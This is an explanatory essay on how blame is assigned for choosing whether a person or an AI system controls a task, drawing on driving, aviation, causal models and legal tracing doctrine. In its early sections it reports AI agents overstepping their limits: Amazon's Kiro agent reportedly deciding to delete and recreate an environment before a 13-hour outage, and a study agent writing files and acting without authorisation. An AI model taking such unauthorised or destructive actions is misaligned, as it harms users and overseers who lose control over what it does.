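# Blame for choosing whether a human or an AI is in control

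## What does it mean to blame someone for choosing who is in control?

Many tasks now have two possible operators, a person and an automated system. A person can drive a car or let its software drive, a pilot can fly by hand or use an automatic system, and a programmer can change code or let an AI agent do it. The controller is the one whose actions steer the task at a given moment. The allocation decision is the choice, made by a person or a system, of which one that is, including the choice to leave things as they are. When the task goes wrong, people can hold the controller responsible for how it acted, and they can also hold someone responsible for putting that controller in charge or failing to remove it.

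Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg describe a case in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. Alan, an AI driving assistant, offers to drive Jane to work, and she accepts. Alan takes a route that seems to have less traffic than usual, though Jane would not have taken it. A crash that neither of them knows about is blocking a street on the way, so they have to turn round and Jane is late. Is Alan responsible for taking the blocked street, or is Jane responsible for letting Alan drive?

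The three researchers built a simulated town around this story. In it, the human knows which roads are closed and the AI knows which are congested, so each sometimes has good reason to defer to the other. Neither can foresee accidents. The researchers call Jane's answer to the offer the "switching decision", and count it as right if, given what she believed at the time, it gave the better chance of arriving on time. In one simulated commute, she does the opposite of what she did in the story. She takes the wheel because the AI is heading for a closure that only she knows about, but an accident on her route makes her late anyway.

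### The choice and the driving

A controller can act badly even when the choice of that controller was good. Suppose Alan had accurate data showing a jam on one street and turned into it anyway. Jane knew that Alan had traffic data and that she had none, so her choice to let Alan drive was sensible, and the fault is in how Alan drove.

The reverse also happens. In a 2026 study, *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent on five tasks. They mostly rated its work a success but still regretted, or felt uneasy, that it had acted without authorisation, which the paper calls "delegation regret". This reaction was strongest in an email task, where all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part. But email also had the lowest average success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other four tasks), so some of the unease there may have been about the result.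 A planning task is a clearer example. The students rated the work highly, but several were surprised to find that the agent had written a schedule file to their directory without telling them. If anything was wrong there, it was that the agent took a step nobody had authorised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the authority that users transfer to an agent from how the agent then uses it.

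The two are easy to confuse in a live dispute. In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, went down. According to four unnamed people in a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error in setting access controls, saying an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Stack quoted the company as calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

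A senior employee who spoke to the newspaper complained that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and Amazon complained about the permissions. Both complaints are about how control was allocated, though the dispute sounds like one over whether to blame a human or a machine. The question of conduct, whether deleting the environment was reasonable for an agent with those permissions, got much less attention. Amazon's remedy also changes how control is allocated, by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

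### The forms the choice takes

Jane made an allocation decision when she switched the AI on, and she would also have made one by declining Alan's offer. Once Alan is driving, she keeps making one for as long as she could take the wheel and doesn't, though she may never think of it that way. If she does take the wheel, that is a takeover, in which the party not in control assumes it. A takeover that the current controller did not request is an override. Sometimes the machine signals that a person must assume control (a takeover request, which regulations often call a transition demand), and the person answers or ignores it. The machine can also change who is in control, either through a handover, in which it gives control to the person, or by overriding the person.

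One flight involved both an automatic override and the pilots' decision to let it stand. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado. As AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) recounts, Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically, selected an airport near Denver, flew there and landed, while wrongly broadcasting that the pilot was incapacitated. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks, and they left the system engaged. Their company cited cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's all-or-nothing design, and said the pilots had been ready to resume manual control. Although the landing went well, The Air Current reported that some onlookers praised the pilots for relying on Autoland and others condemned them for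 it.

The party not in control can make a mistake by stepping in or by failing to. In a missed intervention, the controller errs and the other party fails to act. In a bad intervention, the controller is doing fine and the other party takes over and causes harm. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, explains that in some cars the human drives while the machine monitors for danger, and in others the roles are reversed.

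Other people have usually decided, well beforehand, which options are open to the person choosing who is in control. Garmin and the Federal Aviation Administration had certified Autoland on the assumption that the crew could do nothing. Garmin worried more about frantic passengers than about conscious pilots, and designed the interface to keep passengers' hands away from the flight controls. As a result, the King Air's pilots could not change radio frequency without cancelling the whole system, according to radio exchanges that The Air Current describes. The flight manual supplement also omitted the fact that Autoland cannot abort a landing and go round again. The pilots had only the two options Garmin had built, and they chose between them without facts that a supervising pilot would want.

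Human-factors researchers have had terms for this since the 1990s. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse", which false alarms commonly cause. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies this concern to chains of AI agents. If a system requests approval too often, the human overseer may get used to approving without looking. At worst, an organisation puts people into the chain without meaningful control, only to absorb liability, a position known as a "moral crumple zone".

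### Kinds of responsibility

A person can be responsible for an allocation decision in one sense but not in another. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), gives the example of a visitor who breaks a valuable vase because a running child knocks him into it. The visitor is causally responsible, since his movement helped to break the vase. But he is not to blame, because on the usual analysis blame requires that a person had control over what happened and knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, what might follow.

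Duff places answerability between cause and blame. Someone who drives into a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation, which may be a justification (swerving was the only way to miss a small boy) or an excuse (the steering failed despite conscientious maintenance). The driver is to blame if the explanation is missing or inadequate, as when he swerved to miss a snail. In a variant that closely resembles decisions about control, the steering did fail and the driver could not have avoided the collision at that moment, but he had neglected to have the car checked. He is then to blame for that neglect. Similarly, a person who could do nothing in the last seconds before a crash may have to answer for having let the machine drive. Jane is answerable for accepting Alan's offer, but she has a good answer because she had no way of knowing about the crash.

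How much a person contributed to an outcome is a separate question from whether they chose who was in control. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) presents evidence for a model of joint work on a task, in which people working with a far more capable system bear only a small share of causal responsibility, even if they formally hold a major role. Jane contributed nothing to Alan's choice of street, but she alone accepted the offer, so a person can have a small share in the conduct and still have made the whole choice of who was in control. Observers may not separate the two. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants recognised the leading causal role of an AI that chose and carried out its own means to a goal, but still tended to hold the humans causally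 responsible.

Punishment requires more than blame. The state imposes a burden and condemns the offender, and for many offences a criminal court must find intention, knowledge or recklessness, where carelessness would be enough for moral blame. Blame and liability to pay compensation do not always fall on the same party, because the law may make a party pay without fault and some of those whom people blame cannot pay. In the experiment behind *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors first divided fault among a victim, a company that deployed an AI system, a user and the AI itself, and then divided it again without the AI. One participant moved the AI's 15% to the deployer, whose share rose from 40% to 55%, and left the victim at 10% and the user at 35%. A juror who scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion would have put the victim at about 12%, even though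 the victim's behaviour had not changed.

### Who must watch the road

For cars, the engineering body SAE International sets out what the person and the system are each supposed to do in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2 the person drives and must watch the road, even though a level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that a level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At level 3 the system does all the driving while it is engaged, but the person must be available to take over when it requests this. According to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator, levels 4 and 5 need no human driver, level 4 within limited service areas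 and level 5 on all roads. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. The level belongs to the feature in use rather than the car, so pressing a button can change it mid-journey. It also describes expected roles rather than behaviour, so a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The scheme also covers the decision to hand over control. In the SAE role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver determines when engaging the system is appropriate, and at level 3 becomes the "fallback-ready user" by engaging it. A glance away from the road that would be a lapse at level 2 may therefore be proper at level 3.

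### The journey that nobody saw

People who say that Jane should have driven herself usually mean that she would then have arrived on time. That is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, in this case who was in control. Blaming someone for an allocation decision on the basis of such a statement is counterfactual blame, and the difficulty is that nobody saw how the journey would have gone with Jane driving.

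The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Let $u$ be one particular trip, $Y_{AI}(u)$ its result if the AI drives and $Y_{H}(u)$ its result if the human drives. The effect of choosing the AI is the difference

$$Y_{AI}(u) - Y_{H}(u),$$

and only one of the two terms can ever be observed. Holland describes two ways round the problem. An investigator can assume that the same thing would behave the same way on another occasion, as people do when they flick a light switch and conclude that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Or the investigator can give up on the single case and compare averages over many. Both depend on assumptions that are usually untestable.

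*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the robotaxi company's cars drove around Phoenix with trained operators behind the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. Whenever an operator had taken over, the researchers simulated whether the car would have hit anything otherwise, running the same version of the driving software from the recorded position, speed and sensor readings. In more than 99.9% of cases it would not have. The other cases produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones in the full data.

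Rerunning the software was not enough, because the researchers also had to model how other people would react. Suppose the AI would have slowed for a pedestrian who was not going to cross, but the operator took over and kept up speed, so the car behind never braked. If the simulation slows the front car but replays the recorded path of the car behind, the two collide, even though the driver behind would probably have braked in reality. A small change in an assumed reaction time can also decide whether a contact occurs. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive", and their simulations cover only a few seconds, while a simulation of Jane's commute would have to cover many minutes.

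They were also estimating the easier of the two missing terms, because engineers can rerun software from the same starting point. Nobody can do that with the King Air's pilots to learn whether they would have landed safely by hand in cloud and ice. The Air Current concludes that there is no simple way to compare a repeatable system like Autoland with a human who may be having a good day or a very bad one.

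Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, though it cautions that no perfect comparison exists. This is a strong reason to let Waymo's system drive in those cities, but an average doesn't show what a particular driver would have done at a particular junction.

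However, an average may be the best information available to someone who has to decide. An ex ante judgement is based on what the person could know when making the decision, while an ex post judgement also uses what happened afterwards. Jane did well ex ante to accept Alan's offer, but ex post, her own route might have got her to work on time. Formal measures of blame have to specify how much weight each kind of judgement gets, and Tsirtsis and colleagues designed an experiment on commutes like Jane's to find out how much weight ordinary observers give each.

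## How can blame for the choice be calculated?

To calculate blame for putting the AI in charge, someone has to work out how the trip would have gone with the human driving. Computer scientists usually do this with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how some of them depend on others. A model of one stretch of road needs only three variables. Let $C$ be the controller (AI or human), $R$ the road conditions and $H$ harm, which is 1 if there is a crash and 0 if there isn't. The equation

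$$H = f(C, R)$$

gives the result for every combination of controller and conditions. It is enough to sort the conditions into four kinds: those in which both controllers would crash, only the AI would, only the human would, or neither would. $R$ then has to cover everything else that affects the result, including whether the human happens to be drowsy.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose the AI was driving in conditions that only the human could have handled, and it crashed. An investigator keeps $R$ as it was, sets $C$ to "human" and solves the equation again. The result is $H = 0$, so there would have been no crash with the human driving. If the conditions had been too much for both, the same intervention would have given $H = 1$. This calculation is easy once there is an equation, but it is hard to know whether the equation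 is right.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how much else would have to change before one person's act became decisive. If the smallest number of changes is $k$, that person's degree of responsibility is

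$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

and it is 0 if the act is not a cause at all. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's supporters has a responsibility of 1.

Choosing the AI has a responsibility of 1 for a crash that only the AI would have had. If the human would have crashed too, the responsibility depends on whether the modeller lets the road conditions vary. If the conditions are fixed, nothing could have made the choice decisive, so its responsibility is 0. If they can vary as the votes do, one change (to conditions that only the human could handle) makes the choice decisive, so its responsibility is 1/2. Fixing the conditions seems right for driving, since a person who picks the driver does not pick the weather, and the calculations below do this. Chockler and Halpern also let a modeller exclude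 unreasonable contingencies.

Responsibility in this sense ignores what the person knew. Blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is expected responsibility. It takes each situation $s$ that the person thought possible before acting, multiplies the responsibility in that situation by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{responsibility}(s).$$

In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman who had the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

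The probabilities can come from what the person believed, what the person should have believed, or what the person believes after the event. Suppose a doctor's patient dies of a side effect that the doctor had never heard of. The doctor's blame is zero based on what the doctor believed at the time. It is high based on what the doctor should have believed, if the medical literature documented the danger. It is probably above zero based on what the doctor believes afterward, because the death is evidence of the danger. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant.

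### The cost of choosing otherwise

By design, this measure leaves out how good the alternatives were. It counts the ways in which letting the AI drive could go wrong, without subtracting the ways in which letting the human drive could. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make the comparison explicit. Let $a$ be what the person did, $a'$ an alternative, and $\Pr_a(\varphi)$ the probability of the bad outcome $\varphi$ if the person does $a$. Then

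$$\delta(a, a') = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr\nolimits_{a}(\varphi) - \Pr\nolimits_{a'}(\varphi)\bigr)$$

is the extra risk that the person took by not choosing $a'$.

They then allow for what the alternative would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for doing nothing, although his doing nothing made all the difference. With $c$ for the cost of an act, the degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

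$$\delta(a, a') \times \frac{N - \max\bigl(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\bigr)}{N}.$$

$N$ is a number greater than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any available alternative gives. (A well-known American formula for negligence also weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent.)

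### Two controllers on one stretch of road

Suppose that on a given stretch the AI would crash with probability 0.02 and the human with probability 0.05, and that conditions in which both would crash have probability 0.015. These rates are invented and far higher than real ones. Then the probability that only the AI would crash is 0.005, the probability that only the human would crash is 0.035, and the probability that neither would crash is 0.945.

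Choosing the AI has an ex ante blameworthiness of zero, because $0.02 - 0.05$ is negative. Choosing the human has a blameworthiness of $0.05 - 0.02 = 0.03$ if the costs are equal. If letting the AI drive would have cost 4 units more, perhaps as a fee, this falls to $0.03 \times 6/10 = 0.018$ when $N$ is 10 and to 0.0288 when $N$ is 100. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 0.005 for choosing the AI and 0.035 for choosing the human, so even the better choice gets a little blame.

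Now suppose that someone chose the AI and it crashed. The chance that the human would have avoided this crash is

$$1 - \frac{0.015}{0.02} = 25\%.$$

This is also Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame when it is calculated from the probabilities that a person should hold after the crash. If the two drivers' failures were independent, the probability that both would crash would be $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, and the chance that the human would have avoided the AI's crash would be 95%. If someone instead chose the human and the human crashed, the chance that the AI would have avoided the crash would be $1 - 0.015/0.05 = 70\%$, or 98% if failures were independent.

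| Probability that both would crash | After an AI crash, chance that the human would have avoided it | After a human crash, chance that the AI would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never the same conditions) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 (independent failures) | 95% | 98% |
| 0.015 (the example) | 25% | 70% |
| 0.02 (every AI crash would also be a human crash) | 0% | 60% |

The crash rates are the same in every row, so the ex ante blameworthiness, which depends only on those rates, is the same too. After a crash, how much reason there is to regret the choice depends heavily on how much the two drivers' failures overlap. Black ice or another car jumping a red light might make either driver crash, so such crashes give little reason for regret. If the AI brakes hard for a plastic bag, or the human falls asleep, the other driver would probably have done better.

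Crash statistics can't show how often the human and the AI would both have crashed on the same trip, because only one of them drives on each trip. Two experts could agree on both crash rates and still disagree completely about whether the human would have avoided a particular crash by the AI. Simulations like Waymo's can narrow the disagreement, and so can evidence about the crash itself, such as ice on the road.

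A high figure after the crash does not make the choice bad. Over 100,000 trips on this stretch, the AI would crash 2,000 times and the human 5,000 times. The human would have avoided 500 of the AI's crashes, and each of those gives someone grounds to say the human should have been driving. Choosing the AI also prevents 3,500 crashes the human would have had, but nobody sees those. Condemning the choice because of the 500 would be outcome bias, the error of judging a decision by its result.

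### Choices made in sequence

During a journey, a driver may switch the AI on, ignore a warning, take over and hand back control. The AI also makes decisions, and each of them sees things that the other doesn't. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends causal models to sequences like this. Each agent has an information state, which is whatever it bases its next action on, and a policy, which links information states to actions. To find out what would have happened if one action had been different, the researchers keep the chance events of the actual run, change the action and replay the rest, with the other agents responding according to their policies.

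These responses can change the answer. Suppose a driver takes over, which switches off the car's emergency braking, and then hits a wall. An investigator who imagines the AI still in control has to imagine the braking switched on as well.

Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin who watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern and Pearl's standard definition of causation counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because it lets an investigator imagine the antidote in the wine while leaving the poison there. But the assassin would have switched drinks too, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Under the new definition, only the assassin's act is a cause, because changing that alone would have saved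 the victim. In longer sequences, the new definition allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the imagined version of events.

Several different sets of changes might have prevented the harm, and each counts as a separate cause $c$. The responsibility of agent $i$ is a weighted average over all of them,

$$\frac{\sum_c b_c \, (m_c / k_c)}{\sum_c b_c},$$

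where $m_c$ is the number of $i$'s actions in the cause, $k_c$ is the number of actions that would have to change, and $b_c$ is the weight. The count $k_c$ leaves out any further mistakes that $i$ would have made in the imagined version. Without this, an assassin who would have tried again after holding back once could have a responsibility of 1/2, since two of his actions would have to change. With it, his responsibility is 1. An AI that wrongly kept control at one junction, and would have kept it at the next one too, likewise gets no discount for its persistence.

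The researchers tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games that a team of two failed to win. In games where the team made 12 moves, the Halpern–Pearl definition typically counted as causes at least two moves that the information rule excludes. Correcting for breaches of the two new requirements changed the players' combined responsibility, and the maximum change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the method weighted the causes.

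The method assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy and all the chance events. Where the process is random, different causal models can fit the same observed behaviour but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. The overlap is an example, since a model with an overlap of 0.001 and one with an overlap of 0.015 produce the same crash rates. Searching every alternative sequence is also slow, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search that samples sequences.

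With software, an investigator can often run the alternative that wasn't chosen. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace one step in an AI agent's work, rerun the task from that point and compare the results. An engineer could use them to test whether a task would have succeeded if the agent had stopped to ask for approval, but would still have to guess how the person would have answered.

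### What the AI ought to have known

An AI that decides whether to ask a person for help is making an allocation decision. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, study systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They compare the whole system with one in which the human decides everything, using the same difference in risk as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and a discount for the savings. They treat an individual error as inevitable if the human working alone would also have made it, and as avoidable otherwise. They hold the human responsible for inevitable errors in cases the AI flagged, and the AI and whoever designed the flagging responsible for all other errors.

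The researchers tried this on 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, was 0.896 for the "doctor" alone and 0.831 for the shared system. They take this drop as the measure of blame for introducing the shared system, although they define that blame as a difference in the probability of error, which F1 scores don't measure. Of the shared system's errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. The AI and its designers are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors.

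The 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not flag are the most contentious, because asking the "doctor" would not have prevented them. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI responsible, because they think it should always consider whether asking could help. That is a reasonable criticism of how the AI made its decision, since it could not have predicted that the doctor would be wrong too, but it is a weaker basis for compensation, since the patient would have received the same wrong diagnosis either way.

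The framework also uses a fixed rule for what the AI ought to have known, whereas Chockler and Halpern's approach would need a probability for each case. Under that rule, an AI that flagged every X-ray would never be responsible for an error. The rule for single errors doesn't penalize asking too often, because the discount for savings applies only to the system as a whole.

### Whose probabilities?

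Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula works with any probabilities, but they argue that a person's own are often the wrong ones to use. A driver who has had several beers may believe that an accident is unlikely, but that belief should not reduce the blame. The same applies to overconfidence about driving. Suppose the human in the example switches the AI off, believing that his own crash probability is 0.01 when it is really 0.05. His blameworthiness is zero if calculated from his estimate, but 0.03 if calculated from the true probability.

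Blaming the driver based on the true figures is fair only if he could have known them. The manufacturer often has the best data on how the AI drives, and nobody has good data on how this driver would cope with this road. If the manufacturer supplies the figures, it has a stake in what they show.

An investigator may have to estimate how each party tends to behave. For such cases, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes that nobody should receive more blame than they would if the investigator knew everything. This safeguard is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In the paper's simulations, calculations from a single best estimate typically blamed someone too much. The safeguard prevented that, but it left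 more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew.

### Compared with what?

Choosing the AI was blameless in the example above because the only alternative was the human. If the person could also have stayed at home, with no risk of a crash, choosing the AI has a blameworthiness of 0.02 before costs. If staying at home would have cost 8 units more and $N$ is 10, the blameworthiness falls to 0.004. Because the formula takes the highest value over all alternatives, adding an option can raise blame but never lower it. Whoever lists the options therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

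*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test for responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have taken an action that was guaranteed to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. Neither driver in the example can guarantee a safe trip. Unless staying at home counts as an option, nobody who chooses between the two is responsible under this test, even if they knowingly pick the worse driver. The test seems too lenient for decisions about control, which are nearly always choices between risks.

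In traffic there is also no neutral option of doing nothing, since staying put can cause a crash too. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore compare each move with a prescribed default. They count the moves that car $j$ can make without colliding, and measure how far car $i$ has reduced that number:

$$\frac{n_{\text{default}} - n_{\text{actual}}}{n_{\text{default}}}.$$

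Here $n_{\text{default}}$ is the number of safe moves $j$ would have if $i$ had made the default move, and $n_{\text{actual}}$ is the number $j$ actually has. In one of the paper's cases, two cars are in a lane and the rear one moves forward one square, which leaves the front car five safe moves. If the default is to stay put, the front car would have had six, so the score is $1/6$, or about 0.17, and the move is assertive. If the default is to move forward two squares, the front car would have had four, so the score is $-0.25$ and the same move is courteous.

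This measure could help judge handovers. An AI that returns control just before an obstacle leaves the person fewer safe moves than one that returns it early, even if the person then makes the final mistake. But the measure covers only a single instant, treats all moves as equally likely and doesn't account for what anyone believed, so it can show who restricted whose options but not who was to blame.

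### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a popular way to divide a loss among the parties that contributed to it. Each party's share is the average improvement from correcting its behaviour, taken over every possible order in which the parties could be corrected one at a time. The shares add up to the whole loss. Qi and colleagues object that a party may get more blame simply because it contributes more to the task.

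A more serious problem is that a party can do better and be blamed more. The 2021 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues gives an example with two agents, each of which picks 0, 1 or 2. The result is worth nothing if both pick 0. It is worth 2 if both pick 2 or if one picks 2 and the other 0, and 0.9 otherwise. If both pick 0, the loss compared with the best result is 2, either agent could have prevented it alone, and each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent picks 1 instead, the result improves to 0.9 and the loss shrinks to 1.1, but the second agent can no longer reduce it, so the first gets the full blame of 1.1.

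This matters if blame is meant to influence behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh a goal, such as a short journey, against penalties for being responsible for a collision. An agent that only minimised its Shapley penalty would pick 0 rather than 1, although the result is worse.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also simulated a case similar to supervised driving. Two agents steer one figure across a grid, and the second can override the first for a small penalty, relying on a model of how the first behaves. The second agent does best when its model is accurate, so it should receive the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value didn't assign it the least blame there.

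The same paper proves that any method, not just the Shapley value, will sometimes raise an agent's blame for doing better if it distributes the whole loss, treats equal contributors equally, and spares those who contributed nothing. One alternative is to blame each party for the improvement it could have made alone, which never penalises better conduct. But if a crash could have been avoided only by the AI asking for help and the driver being alert enough to give it, this method blames neither of them, because neither could have prevented the crash alone.

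## Can a person be responsible for harm that happened while the machine was in control?

Suppose Jane's car is driving itself at dusk and fails to brake for a cyclist. She looks up a second before the impact, too late to do anything. At that moment she lacks the control that blame normally requires. But twenty minutes earlier she had complete control over whether to switch the system on, and some idea of what it could do. If she is responsible for the cyclist's injuries, it is probably because she chose to switch it on.

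### From the drunk driver to the autopilot

Philosophers use the term "tracing" for locating responsibility for an outcome in an earlier choice. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and drives home with such slow reflexes that he runs over a pedestrian he couldn't have stopped in time to avoid. His responsibility traces back to the drinking, because he could have stopped drinking and everyone knows or should know that alcohol impairs driving.

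Lawyers call the same idea *actio libera in causa*, meaning an act that is free in its cause though not in itself. *Actio Libera in Causa* (Dimock 2013) distinguishes two uses of it. A court may hold someone liable for an involuntary act because he brought on the state that made it involuntary. It may also refuse someone a defence because he deliberately created the conditions for it, as when a man provokes an attack so that he can plead self-defence.

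German courts don't apply the doctrine to drunk driving, though a separate offence of dangerous intoxication covers people who do wrong when they are too drunk to be guilty of the original crime. As Goldberg, Child and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prior-fault blame in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands*, the majority view in Germany is that someone who gets drunk in order to commit a crime has already begun to commit it. In 1996 Germany's highest criminal court ruled that this reasoning cannot cover driving offences, because getting drunk is not the beginning of driving a car. Switching on an autopilot avoids that difficulty because it is part of making the journey.

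To trace the collision back to Jane's choice, someone has to show five things:

1. When the car hit the cyclist, Jane could not prevent it.
2. Earlier, she freely switched the system on when she could have driven herself.
3. She knew then, or should have known, that the system might miss a cyclist in poor light.
4. The collision happened because of that weakness, and not because a tyre burst.
5. She had no good enough reason to take the risk.

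The last of these is easy to overlook, because drinking makes every driver worse and so nobody asks whether Dan was right to drink before driving. But an autopilot can make a trip safer, and if it does, switching it on was not a fault, so there is no earlier fault to trace the collision back to.

The cases also differ in who acts. Dan hits the pedestrian himself, whereas Jane only fails to take over at dusk. Tracing fits that failure well. If the system required her to watch the road and she started a film instead, her inability to step in is her own doing, just as Dan's slow reflexes are his. Tracing fits the car's mistake less well, because that mistake was never Jane's act, free or unfree.

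### What she could have foreseen

The main objection to tracing, made by Vargas (2005) in *The Trouble with Tracing*, is that people often seem responsible for harm they could not have foreseen at the earlier time when they had control. In his best-known case, a 15-year-old called Jeff sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. He succeeds, and in middle age, as a manager, he lays off employees cruelly without noticing that he is being cruel. Even if he can't help it by then, he still seems responsible for how he treats them, though he could not have foreseen those layoffs at 15. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, refine their account of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

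Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff need not have foreseen the details. They think it is enough that he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They say something similar about another of Vargas's characters, who comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his niece in the air and drops her. He could have known he might drop her, even though he couldn't have known he would. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also thinks that a closer look at what people have to know makes the problem much smaller.

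This reply applies to Jane, but it may apply too broadly. She couldn't have foreseen that the car would hit this cyclist at this junction, but she could have foreseen that it might fail to detect a cyclist in poor light if the manual or an earlier trip had warned her. She could certainly have foreseen that it might make some mistake and hurt someone, but so can anyone who uses any car, including people who choose the safest one available. If foresight that broad is enough, a lack of foresight will hardly ever excuse anyone.

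Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, proposes a stricter rule: the outcome must be foreseeable under the same description for which others blame the person. In one of his cases, Cindy Talock drinks three cups of vodka punch at a party without knowing that somebody has spiked it with a drug, then tries to drive home with no real control over what she is doing. Even if she is culpable for doing something ill-advised, it doesn't follow that she is culpable for the driving. By this rule, Jane is responsible only if she had reason to expect roughly the kind of trouble that occurred. That seems right, and it means her responsibility depends heavily on what the manufacturer told her.

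Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, points out that Jeff at least decided to become a certain way. Other people change gradually, and there is no moment when they should have noticed the risk. Shabo tentatively suggests keeping the foreseeability requirement for cases like drunk driving. But he allows that people may be responsible for the cumulative effect of what they freely did over a long period, even if they could not have foreseen it at any particular time. A driver who watches the road closely in her first week with an autopilot, and hardly at all after a year, is in some ways more like these people than like Dan. Nobody could name the trip when she decided to stop watching. But her case is easier than the ones that trouble Shabo, since every trip gives her a new chance to notice the habit.

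### Blaming the choice itself

Tiffany would give up tracing altogether. He thinks a person is to blame for the earlier act, and the later harm is a consequence of it, as a death is a consequence of firing a gun. He reaches this view through Canadian criminal law. Under a provision that the Supreme Court struck down in 2022, a defendant's intention to get drunk to any degree could stand in for the intention to commit an assault. Parliament then amended the provision to require that the risk was objectively foreseeable. Tiffany thinks even the new version blames people too much. If a man carelessly drinks himself into a stupor and attacks someone, the court can convict him as if he had meant to do it.

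If Jane was careless in switching the system on, then, she is to blame for that carelessness and for the injuries as its result, but not as if she had driven into the cyclist herself. (Whether the injuries make her more blameworthy than a driver who took the same risk and hit nobody is the problem of moral luck.)

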